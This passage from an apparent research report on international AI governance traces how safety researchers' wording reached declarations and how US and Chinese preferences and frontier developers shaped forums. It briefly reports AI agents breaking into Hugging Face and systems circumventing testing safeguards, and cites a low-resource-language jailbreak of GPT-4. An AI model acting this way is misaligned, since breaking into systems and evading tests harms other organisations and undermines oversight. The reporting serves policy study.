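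The UN General Assembly named no severe harm in its 2024 resolutions on AI, but its experts published a brief on loss of control within seven months of their appointment. Pouget and colleagues had warned in 2024 of the opposite result, that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the content on AI risks.

Bengio also briefed the Security Council in September 2025. He said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. He listed loss of control, malicious use and the concentration of power as the risks most relevant to the Council, as recorded in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The other scientist who spoke, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, argued for smaller models and wider access to them.

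A year later Bengio returned as co-chair of a UN body, with a recent incident to discuss. He named the same three threats and proposed a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also quotes Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked. Delangue warned against fear-based narratives, so the company did not endorse the safety researchers' account of the danger.

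### Which phrases reached an adopted text

A researcher can speak at every meeting without changing anything, so wording from an expert text that reappears in a text governments adopted would be better evidence of influence.

The clearest example comes from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where ministers used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". The Alignment Research Center had used that phrase in 2023, when it tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with new obstacles. The phrase is unusual, and officials probably wouldn't have come up with it on their own.

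Another part of the ministers' sentence resembles a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang first convened these private meetings of senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, the ministers in Seoul wrote of replication "without explicit human approval or permission".

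| Wording or idea | Expert source | Later text | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous replication and adaptation" | Alignment Research Center, 2023 | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Strong, because the term is unusual |
| "Without explicit human approval" | Beijing dialogue, March 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Moderate: the dates fit, but the words are ordinary |
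| "Issues of control relating to alignment" | Research on AI alignment | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Moderate: the vocabulary is the researchers', but no single source is known |
| Models "making copies of themselves" | Research on self-replication | G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Indirect: companies had made a similarly worded commitment to the White House in July |
| Goals, capabilities and environment | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | UN panel's brief, 2026 | Strong, but no government adopted the brief |

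Bengio chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the repetition in the last row shows an idea moving within one group of experts. The brief also describes loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system. The nearest earlier wording is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Bengio also helped to draft. The code refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

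Other efforts have put researchers in contact with officials but have had less effect on the wording of official texts. AI Safety Connect, founded by Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe, planned to gather about 100 officials, company staff and researchers during the General Assembly's session in September 2025. The programme included a call for international "red lines" on AI, backed by more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations. Five months later, governments in New Delhi endorsed a declaration that named no risks.

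### The dispute over the network's influence

Critics argue that a small, well-funded network has made governments treat one set of worries as the main problem with AI. Politico made this case about Britain as early as September 2023, in *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines the network in more depth, covering its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. According to the paper, an "AI safety epistemic community" formed when communities interested in existential risk merged with those interested in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources. Large donations support this community, and its members work across companies, universities and policy organisations. The study explains how the network maintains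 its beliefs and membership, but it did not test whether members changed the text of a declaration.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, extended the criticism to the UN. They found that the Panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and given much less attention to the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. This emphasis matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. The Panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not published the amounts or the members' individual interests. They said this was not evidence of capture, but that without a published method for choosing topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects scientific judgement or who happened to be on the Panel.

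The September brief drew a sharper attack. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the agents did what OpenAI built them to do, since the company had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits. The paper argues that governments should hold the company liable, and that talk of loss of control shifts the blame to the model. The Panel had made some of the same points. Its press release said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the brief traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". The two sides agree on much of what happened but differ over whether to call it a control problem, which is the difference between a 3 and a 1 for words on the coverage scale.

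The journalist Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the UN panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, examined Bengio's overlapping roles. In 2025, Britain gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, under which Mila, the institute Bengio founded, would provide staff for the Safety Report. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a British research programme that awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, another organisation he founded, though the board has no part in choosing grants. Kahl alleges no misconduct and praises the UN panel's checks, which include declarations of interests before nomination. He is concerned that nobody examines the combination of roles, since each institution examines its own appointment.

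The network draws heavily on a few regions. Of the 24 people in the 2026 Safety Report's writing group, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing has a listed employer outside Europe and North America.

Defenders can point out that the same list includes Sayash Kapoor, a well-known sceptic of catastrophic forecasts, and that Arvind Narayanan, another sceptic, was a senior adviser. Chinese researchers have also raised these dangers through their own institutions. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a paper for the World Internet Conference that includes a section on preventing major global risks. Critics of the network have had access as well. Virginia Dignum, for example, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

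The adopted texts do not support the charge that safety researchers crowded present harms out of diplomacy in more than a few forums. Twelve of the sixteen forums scored 1 for words, meaning their texts named nothing graver than ordinary harms. Even the Bletchley Declaration lists bias, fairness and privacy before catastrophic harm.

The critics have a better case about the expert reports. Bengio's team left bias and privacy to the UN panel in 2026. If Tucker and colleagues are right about the preliminary report, the UN panel gave the most prominence to the same frontier risks as Bengio's team. Governments that want a scientific assessment of discrimination or surveillance have reason to ask which of the two bodies will write it.

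### Did the worry come before the invitation?

A government that already fears catastrophe will invite researchers who study it. Their presence would then result from the host's concern, and the forum might have produced the same text without them.

Britain in 2023 partly fits this objection. Sunak's government announced the summit in June, before it named the taskforce's advisory board, so those advisers can't have caused the decision to hold it. They may still have influenced the declaration's contents. Singapore is a similar case. Its government organised the meetings behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) to increase investment in safety research. Experts supplied the priorities, but the government had already decided that a list of safety priorities was needed.

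The high scores also come from fewer independent cases than they seem to. Bengio advised the British taskforce, chaired the report that ministers received in Seoul and then became co-chair of the UN panel. Kahl raises the possibility of a "Matthew effect", in which recognition attracts more recognition. The public record does not show whether each government judged Bengio's expertise for itself or relied on his previous appointment.

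The UN panel is stronger evidence for the researchers' influence because its membership depended less on a host already worried about AI risk. Its members came from an open call, the General Assembly of 193 states appointed them, and they elected their own co-chairs. However, the Secretary-General, who had been warning the Security Council about catastrophic AI risk since 2023, drew up the list of nominees.

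Giving AI safety researchers access to a forum does not always lead it to address catastrophic risk. Governments had the first full International AI Safety Report before the Paris summit, yet the only risk participants named in their statement was to the integrity of information.

Safety researchers had even better access in New Delhi. India had nominated an expert to advise on the Safety Report, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords, in which he called safety and security "critical priorities" and noted that the report covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities. On 20 February 2026, during the summit, Bengio discussed the report with a panel that included Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The declaration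 still named no risk. Ignorance cannot explain the omission, because the host's own minister had written a foreword to a summary of the evidence.

The UN panel released its preliminary report five days before the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, yet the co-chairs did not include catastrophic harm or loss of control in their areas of agreement. Safety researchers seem to have influenced the wording in Seoul, where the hosts wanted to discuss severe risks. Researchers had provided evidence before the meetings in Paris, New Delhi and Geneva, but governments did not use it.

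## The preferences of the United States and China

Governments had the researchers' evidence before the meetings in Paris, New Delhi and Geneva but left it out of their texts. One possible reason is that the United States or China did not want it included. As Costa Rica's minister pointed out in Geneva, the two countries produce most of the notable AI models and hold most of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Other governments have little use for a text on frontier AI that neither country will follow, so a host who expects one of them to object to a sentence has a good reason not to propose it.

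### How a great power gets its way

The American political scientist Daniel Drezner developed this kind of argument in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), a book about why governments coordinate regulation on some subjects and not on others. He argued that the outcome depends on the great powers, which he defined by the size of their home markets. Foreign firms that want to sell in a large market adapt to its rules, so its government has less to lose if international talks fail. The great powers can usually get effective common rules if they agree, but smaller states, international organisations and campaigners cannot produce such rules without that agreement.

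Drezner predicted four outcomes:

- Harmonised standards, when the great powers agree with one another and with most other states. A universal body can then write the rules.
- Club standards, when the great powers agree but many other states object. They write the rules in a small forum and press the rest to follow.
- Rival standards, when the great powers disagree and each recruits allies. On genetically modified food, the United States preferred the World Trade Organization and the European Union preferred a UN protocol on biosafety.
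- Sham standards, when interests diverge all round. Governments sign a text that nobody can enforce.

In 2007 the great powers in this sense were the United States and the EU. China belongs on the list for AI because of its models and computing power, but the EU still has a large market.

A great power that dislikes a subject can respond in three ways. It can veto a text, either by refusing consent where the rules require it or by making others reluctant to ask for it. It can move the subject to a setting with fewer or friendlier partners. Or it can build a rival body, which Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called "competitive regime creation" in 2014. Guey and colleagues apply their work to China. If a power has used a veto, the final text should be weaker than the draft. If it has moved the subject, the subject should be absent from one forum while the same government discusses it in another.

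### American policy from Biden to Trump

Under President Joe Biden, the United States backed strong language about AI risks in small forums. It joined the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the G7's code of conduct, the three texts that score 3 for words. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a London speech that AI-made bioweapons could endanger millions of lives.

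The United States took a different approach at the UN. Less than five months after Bletchley, the same administration led General Assembly resolution 78/265, which did not mention any severe harm, and in July 2024 it supported China's resolution on capacity-building. This fits Drezner's theory quite well, since the United States discussed the gravest dangers in clubs and offered the General Assembly, where all UN members sit, a text on development that nearly everyone could accept.

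President Donald Trump's administration changed American policy on international forums more than it changed the official view of AI's dangers. It refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. In July it published *America's AI Action Plan*, which said that too many efforts in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. But the plan also told federal agencies to test whether frontier models could help carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

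That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). Five months later, he repeated in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points to the words "voluntary" and "non-binding" in the declaration and suggests that Washington may accept soft cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions.

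The declaration may also have been easier to endorse because it did not mention risk. But American officials' public objections were to institutions and regulation. They did not say they would have refused a sentence about biological weapons, and no published draft shows that India removed one at their request.

Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This was somewhat milder than the 2025 statement, since he objected to where the dialogue might lead and not to the dialogue itself.

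The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump, followed six days later. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The administration would have had little reason to ask for either if it thought frontier AI was harmless.

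### Chinese policy and the new organisation in Shanghai

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for AI to always remain under human control, cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and a larger voice for developing countries. China also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and wanted discussions at the UN about a new international institution.

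China signed the Bletchley Declaration at an invitation-only meeting organised by a close American ally. It attended the ministerial session in Seoul six months later but did not sign the ministers' statement. In July 2024 it led General Assembly resolution 78/311 on capacity-building.

Chinese officials often say that AI must stay under human control. This counts as a remedy on the coverage scale, so on its own it scores 1. A generous coder could object that insisting on control implies a belief that it could be lost. Some domestic evidence supports this objection. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. That statement would score 3 if a forum adopted it. China's government evidently knows of the idea and allowed an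 official body to publish it, so ignorance does not explain the milder wording that China uses abroad.

The most ambitious Chinese project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 together with a thirteen-point action plan. Guey and colleagues list safety and controllability among the plan's principles, alongside sovereignty, development and open cooperation. Any sovereign state may join WAICO, whatever its political system.

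On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation whose stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system and names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders. At the conference that followed, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and spoke of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

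Xinhua's accounts of the agreement do not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The aims they quote would score 1 for words. Brazil, Indonesia and China had all joined the warning at Bletchley, so at least three founders had already accepted stronger language.

WAICO was less than five months old at the start of December 2026. A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues had given it one point out of five for institutional machinery, on a scale that awards one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement provides a charter and a list of founders. Xinhua's reports of the signing do not mention a budget or voting rules, which will help determine whether WAICO becomes more than a training programme.

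WAICO's agenda competes with those of the Western clubs, which concentrate on safety and rights, but its relationship with the UN looks friendlier. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO came too late to have caused the pattern in the scores, because the last high score dates from May 2024, more than a year before Li proposed the organization.

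China has kept supporting the UN since then. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador took the opposite position to Kratsios, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Five days later the foreign ministry said that the UN should play the central role in AI governance, and that China would also keep talking to the United States through their AI dialogue (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted the two countries to discuss worldwide rules and standards (Xinhua's *Глава МИД КНР призвал к совместным усилиям Китая и США* (2026)).

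### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held a round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

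The dialogue restarted through trade officials. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry later described their talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

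Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the presidents ended their talks on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The next day each government issued its own account of what they had agreed. China's account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describe the American account.

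| Point | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
| Next meeting | "In November 2026" | By November |
| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Uses "AI" throughout | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |

According to the Chinese account, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI". Most UN texts use the same stock pairing, and it scores 1. The American name sounds much graver, but it doesn't raise the score because the administration uses the term for all AI.

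Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. If they do, the dialogue would score 2, because it would be ongoing work with a remit broad enough to cover severe harm.

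Neither government has published how the incident channel would work. A week after Bessent's remarks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for sending an alert matters just as much. In July, agents trained by an American company broke into another company's platform. This was a serious incident by most standards, but it is not obvious that Washington would have had to tell Beijing. Companies usually learn of incidents first, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, considered their absence from the plan a serious gap.

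Earlier hotlines give some reason for doubt. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful, because an alert system requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first.

It is not clear whether the promised dialogue held its November meeting. The presidents exchanged views on AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit and within the deadline. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese readout does not mention a separate session of the dialogue or any progress on the channel, though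 officials could have held a session without announcing it.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Xinhua's readout does not mention one, though Xi's line about human control is compatible with it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported a deal on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's reported remarks.

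### Do they avoid the risk or the forums?

The dialogue suggests that the United States is avoiding multilateral forums more than it is avoiding discussion of the risk. In one week of September, its officials warned the Security Council against global governance and agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. Bessent's list of topics, which includes testing before release and human command of the technology, resembles what ministers discussed in Seoul. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Trump vowed at the APEC summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. But he also told the other leaders that AI's risks needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

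This reading has limits. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because of the American lead in AI, so competition can also restrain the United States in bilateral talks. And although no third country could veto a statement, the two governments still published nothing about catastrophe. Either they have not agreed that it is the problem, or they see no benefit in saying so publicly. Diplomats may be franker in private, but private remarks cannot be counted as coverage.

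China supports the UN, has founded an organisation of its own and talks to the United States. It seems to object mainly to forums in which a few rich countries could set terms for everyone else. Its language about AI risk is milder abroad than at home, which may be because it wants to lead developing countries, most of which give computing power and training a higher priority than warnings.

At APEC, the United States and China have both treated AI as a subject for separate talks. The 2023 leaders' declaration did not mention AI, but that same week the American and Chinese presidents met separately outside San Francisco and agreed to start talks on it. By 2026 the members had reached what the senior Chinese official in charge of preparations called an important consensus on AI, focused on safe deployment and responsible application (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's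 ex-UN envoy says* (2026)). The discussion of human control again took place between the two presidents. This pattern is what we would expect if the two countries were moving the subject out of APEC. It could also mean that an economic forum handled the economic side of AI, since nobody has shown that another member asked for more.

The bilateral talks use a trade mechanism, so treasury and commerce officials can discuss chips, tariffs and AI in one negotiation, which gives each side something to offer. But trade disputes can also disrupt the discussion of AI safety. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres.

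### Texts with and without the two powers

If forums cover only what the United States and China allow, language about catastrophic risk should appear in the texts they backed and not in others. Fifteen of the sixteen forums scored earlier have adopted some wording. The table sorts these fifteen by whether each country signed, endorsed or took part as a member when the text appeared.

| | China backed it or was a member | China did not back it or was not a member |
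|---|---|---|
| **United States backed it or was a member** | Bletchley 3, New Delhi summit 1, G20 1, General Assembly 1, ITU 1 | Seoul 3, G7 3, OECD 1, Council of Europe 1, network of institutes 1 |
| **United States did not back it or was not a member** | Paris summit 1, UNESCO 1, BRICS 1 | ASEAN 1, African Union 1 |

China's backing was clearly not necessary. Two of the three texts that score 3 did not have it.

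The United States backed all three high-scoring forums. This is the best evidence for the explanation, but it rests on only three cases. If the high scores were spread at random among the fifteen forums, there would be about a 26 percent chance that all three fell among the ten the United States backed. The high scores also come from a period of less than seven months, when many other things favoured the subject, including the British government's enthusiasm for it.

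American support was also not enough to get catastrophic risk into a forum's texts. The Biden administration was in office when the General Assembly, the OECD and the Council of Europe produced texts that score 1, and when GPAI's ministers left out the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. The United States belonged to GPAI and had signed the declaration six weeks earlier, so its general attitude to catastrophic risk can't explain the omission. An American preference for keeping the subject in clubs can't explain it either, because GPAI was a club made up largely of American allies.

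ASEAN and the African Union are even harder to explain this way. Neither country belongs to either body, so neither could veto the texts, yet both texts covered only ordinary harms. Some members may have worried about offending a large investor, but development priorities explain the same omission without assuming any pressure. BRICS could have named loss of control without US approval, but its leaders wrote about sovereignty and fair access instead.

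The clearest example of a text that names loss of control without American backing is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. It treats loss of control as a risk that developers of the most advanced models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code even though Trump's administration was criticising European technology rules at the time, while Meta refused. The case shows that the United States and China cannot keep the subject out of every international text. It also supports Drezner's original emphasis on markets, since American companies want European customers. But the EU is a regulator with its own law, unlike the usual forum, so the case does not prove that a summit could do the same.

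The United States has resisted at the UN without success. It voted against appointing the scientific panel, but the panel published a brief on loss of control seven months later. France, which held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026, put frontier AI risk on the agenda despite American misgivings about global governance. Governments did not adopt a warning in either case. American resistance may have less effect on what gets discussed than on whether governments adopt a warning, because hosts and chairs want agreement at that stage.

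### If the powers stay out

One could accept all this and still think the two powers matter most. Even if a hundred other governments warned of loss of control, none of them could order an American or Chinese company to stop training a model. Drezner's theory is about effective regulation. It allows for grave declarations by smaller states but predicts that, like sham standards, they will achieve little. On this view, a three-sentence agreement between Washington and Beijing could achieve more than the Bletchley Declaration, provided that both governments act on it.

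This is a strong point about the consequences of such texts, but it does not explain why some forums cover catastrophic AI risk and others don't. Smaller states have reasons to write about a risk they cannot control. They may want to prepare hospitals and power grids for an attack, or to make the subject harder for the major powers to ignore. They would not have put so much effort into the UN panel if they thought such texts were useless.

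Other countries also control more than this point implies. The EU can set conditions for access to its market. The only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking lithography machines is in the Netherlands, and Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Governments in these places could give a text practical force without controlling any frontier developer. They would still need American cooperation for much of this, because the chip industry depends on American designs and equipment, and the companies that would have to change their behaviour are mostly in California.

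## The presence of frontier developers

The remaining explanation is about frontier developers and combines two claims. The first is that governments have more reason to discuss catastrophic risk if they can regulate the companies whose models might cause it. The second is that governments take up the subject when those companies attend. The claims need separate evidence because a company can sign a text that its own government does not, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did in Paris in November 2026.

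### Where the developers are

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten very large companies, because hardly anyone else could afford the computing power. Each government would regulate the companies in its own territory and could deny advanced chips to those that did not comply. The most important governments would therefore be those that host a developer.

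The table lists the main developers by home country. All seven countries belong to the UN and took part in the four AI summits, so the last column covers only their other forums.

| Home country | Main developers | Other forums it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | G7, G20, OECD, network of institutes, APEC |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | G20, BRICS, APEC |
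| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (American-owned) | G7, G20, OECD, Council of Europe, network of institutes |
| France | Mistral AI | G7, G20, OECD, Council of Europe, network of institutes |
| Canada | Cohere | G7, G20, OECD, network of institutes, APEC |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung | G20, OECD, network of institutes, APEC |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | BRICS |

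Four of the G7's seven members are among these countries, while ASEAN and the African Union include none, which fits the claim about legal authority. But only the American companies, and perhaps the Chinese ones, build models at the frontier. Without the other five rows, the claim predicts almost the same thing as the explanation based on American and Chinese preferences. At least one of the two powers backed 13 of the 15 forum texts scored earlier. If the three high scores had fallen at random among the 15, all three would have had a 63 percent chance of landing in that group, so their being there is very little evidence for either explanation.

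Hosting a developer could also make a government more cautious about warnings, since it has an industry to protect. California shows that this needn't happen. Most leading American developers have their headquarters there, and since January 2026 a state law has required the largest ones to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. But the federal government, not California, negotiates in international forums, and it has been much less willing to sign warnings since 2025.

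### What companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China.

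Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable". One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the point at which a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. Each company would test its models against its thresholds and add safeguards where necessary. If no safeguard was good enough, it would not develop or deploy the model.

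The ministers in Seoul issued their own statement the next day, and they also planned to work on thresholds for severe risk. The claim about attendance predicts that sequence. However, the British and South Korean governments had arranged the company pledges, so the hosts' interest in severe risk could explain both texts.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had signed the commitments, which leaves eight signatories without a published framework, including all three Chinese companies. The ITU cited the finding that only six developers had fully met their commitments, which was based on a stricter test than publishing a framework.

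Companies can also rewrite their published frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The California law now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they still choose most of the thresholds.

Frontier companies also made two pledges at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, neither of them about severe risk, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The first was to produce evidence on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The second was to work with governments on datasets and benchmarks for testing models in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

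Testing in more languages can matter for severe risk. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) showed that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu could bypass the model's safeguards. A company could use the New Delhi pledge to look for that weakness. But the pledge's stated aim was to make AI work well for diverse populations, and a company could meet that aim without testing any dangerous capabilities.

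The companies could also meet the pledges with little extra effort. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published research in 2025 on how people use their products, and better performance in Hindi or Tamil helps to sell those products. Pledges like these let a host announce an agreement with famous companies without raising weapons or loss of control, so the companies' attendance can draw attention away from severe risk. Their attendance probably did not cause the omission in New Delhi, since the Indian government had chosen a programme about development and access.

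The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, attended both the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. Their presence therefore cannot explain why the Bletchley declaration warned of catastrophe and the New Delhi declaration named no risks.

Two cases outside the summits are similar. Leading developers helped to write the OECD's first Hiroshima questionnaire, which left out weapons and self-copying models. In July 2026 the ITU launched a commission whose members include figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its first meeting called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

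### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that developers should slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker.

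Some governments reacted quickly. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the state would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* ["AI warnings have made Støre phone abroad"], 16 September 2026). The article also mentions a warning by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, on social media the week before.

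Five days later Støre headed the list of signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026). The president of the European Commission signed it, as did leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

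The Call's signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards", exploiting vulnerabilities and breaking into real-world systems. Ministers in Seoul had listed getting around safeguards as one way a model might escape oversight, so by the same reading the Call scores 3 for words. A strict coder could give it 2, because the signatories did not say that people might be unable to stop such a system.

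No company signed the Call, and hardly any of the 20 governments that did could regulate a company at the frontier. Canada has Cohere and the United Arab Emirates has G42, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Governments can therefore write about AI systems escaping human control without having legal authority over the developers or getting their signatures.

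The companies still affected the Call. Its signatories cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives", and Støre had made the same argument in the press. The warnings reached governments through an essay, a social media post and the news. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July had also given governments a reason to act, and the Call mentions the incidents before the warnings.

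### The Paris declaration of November 2026

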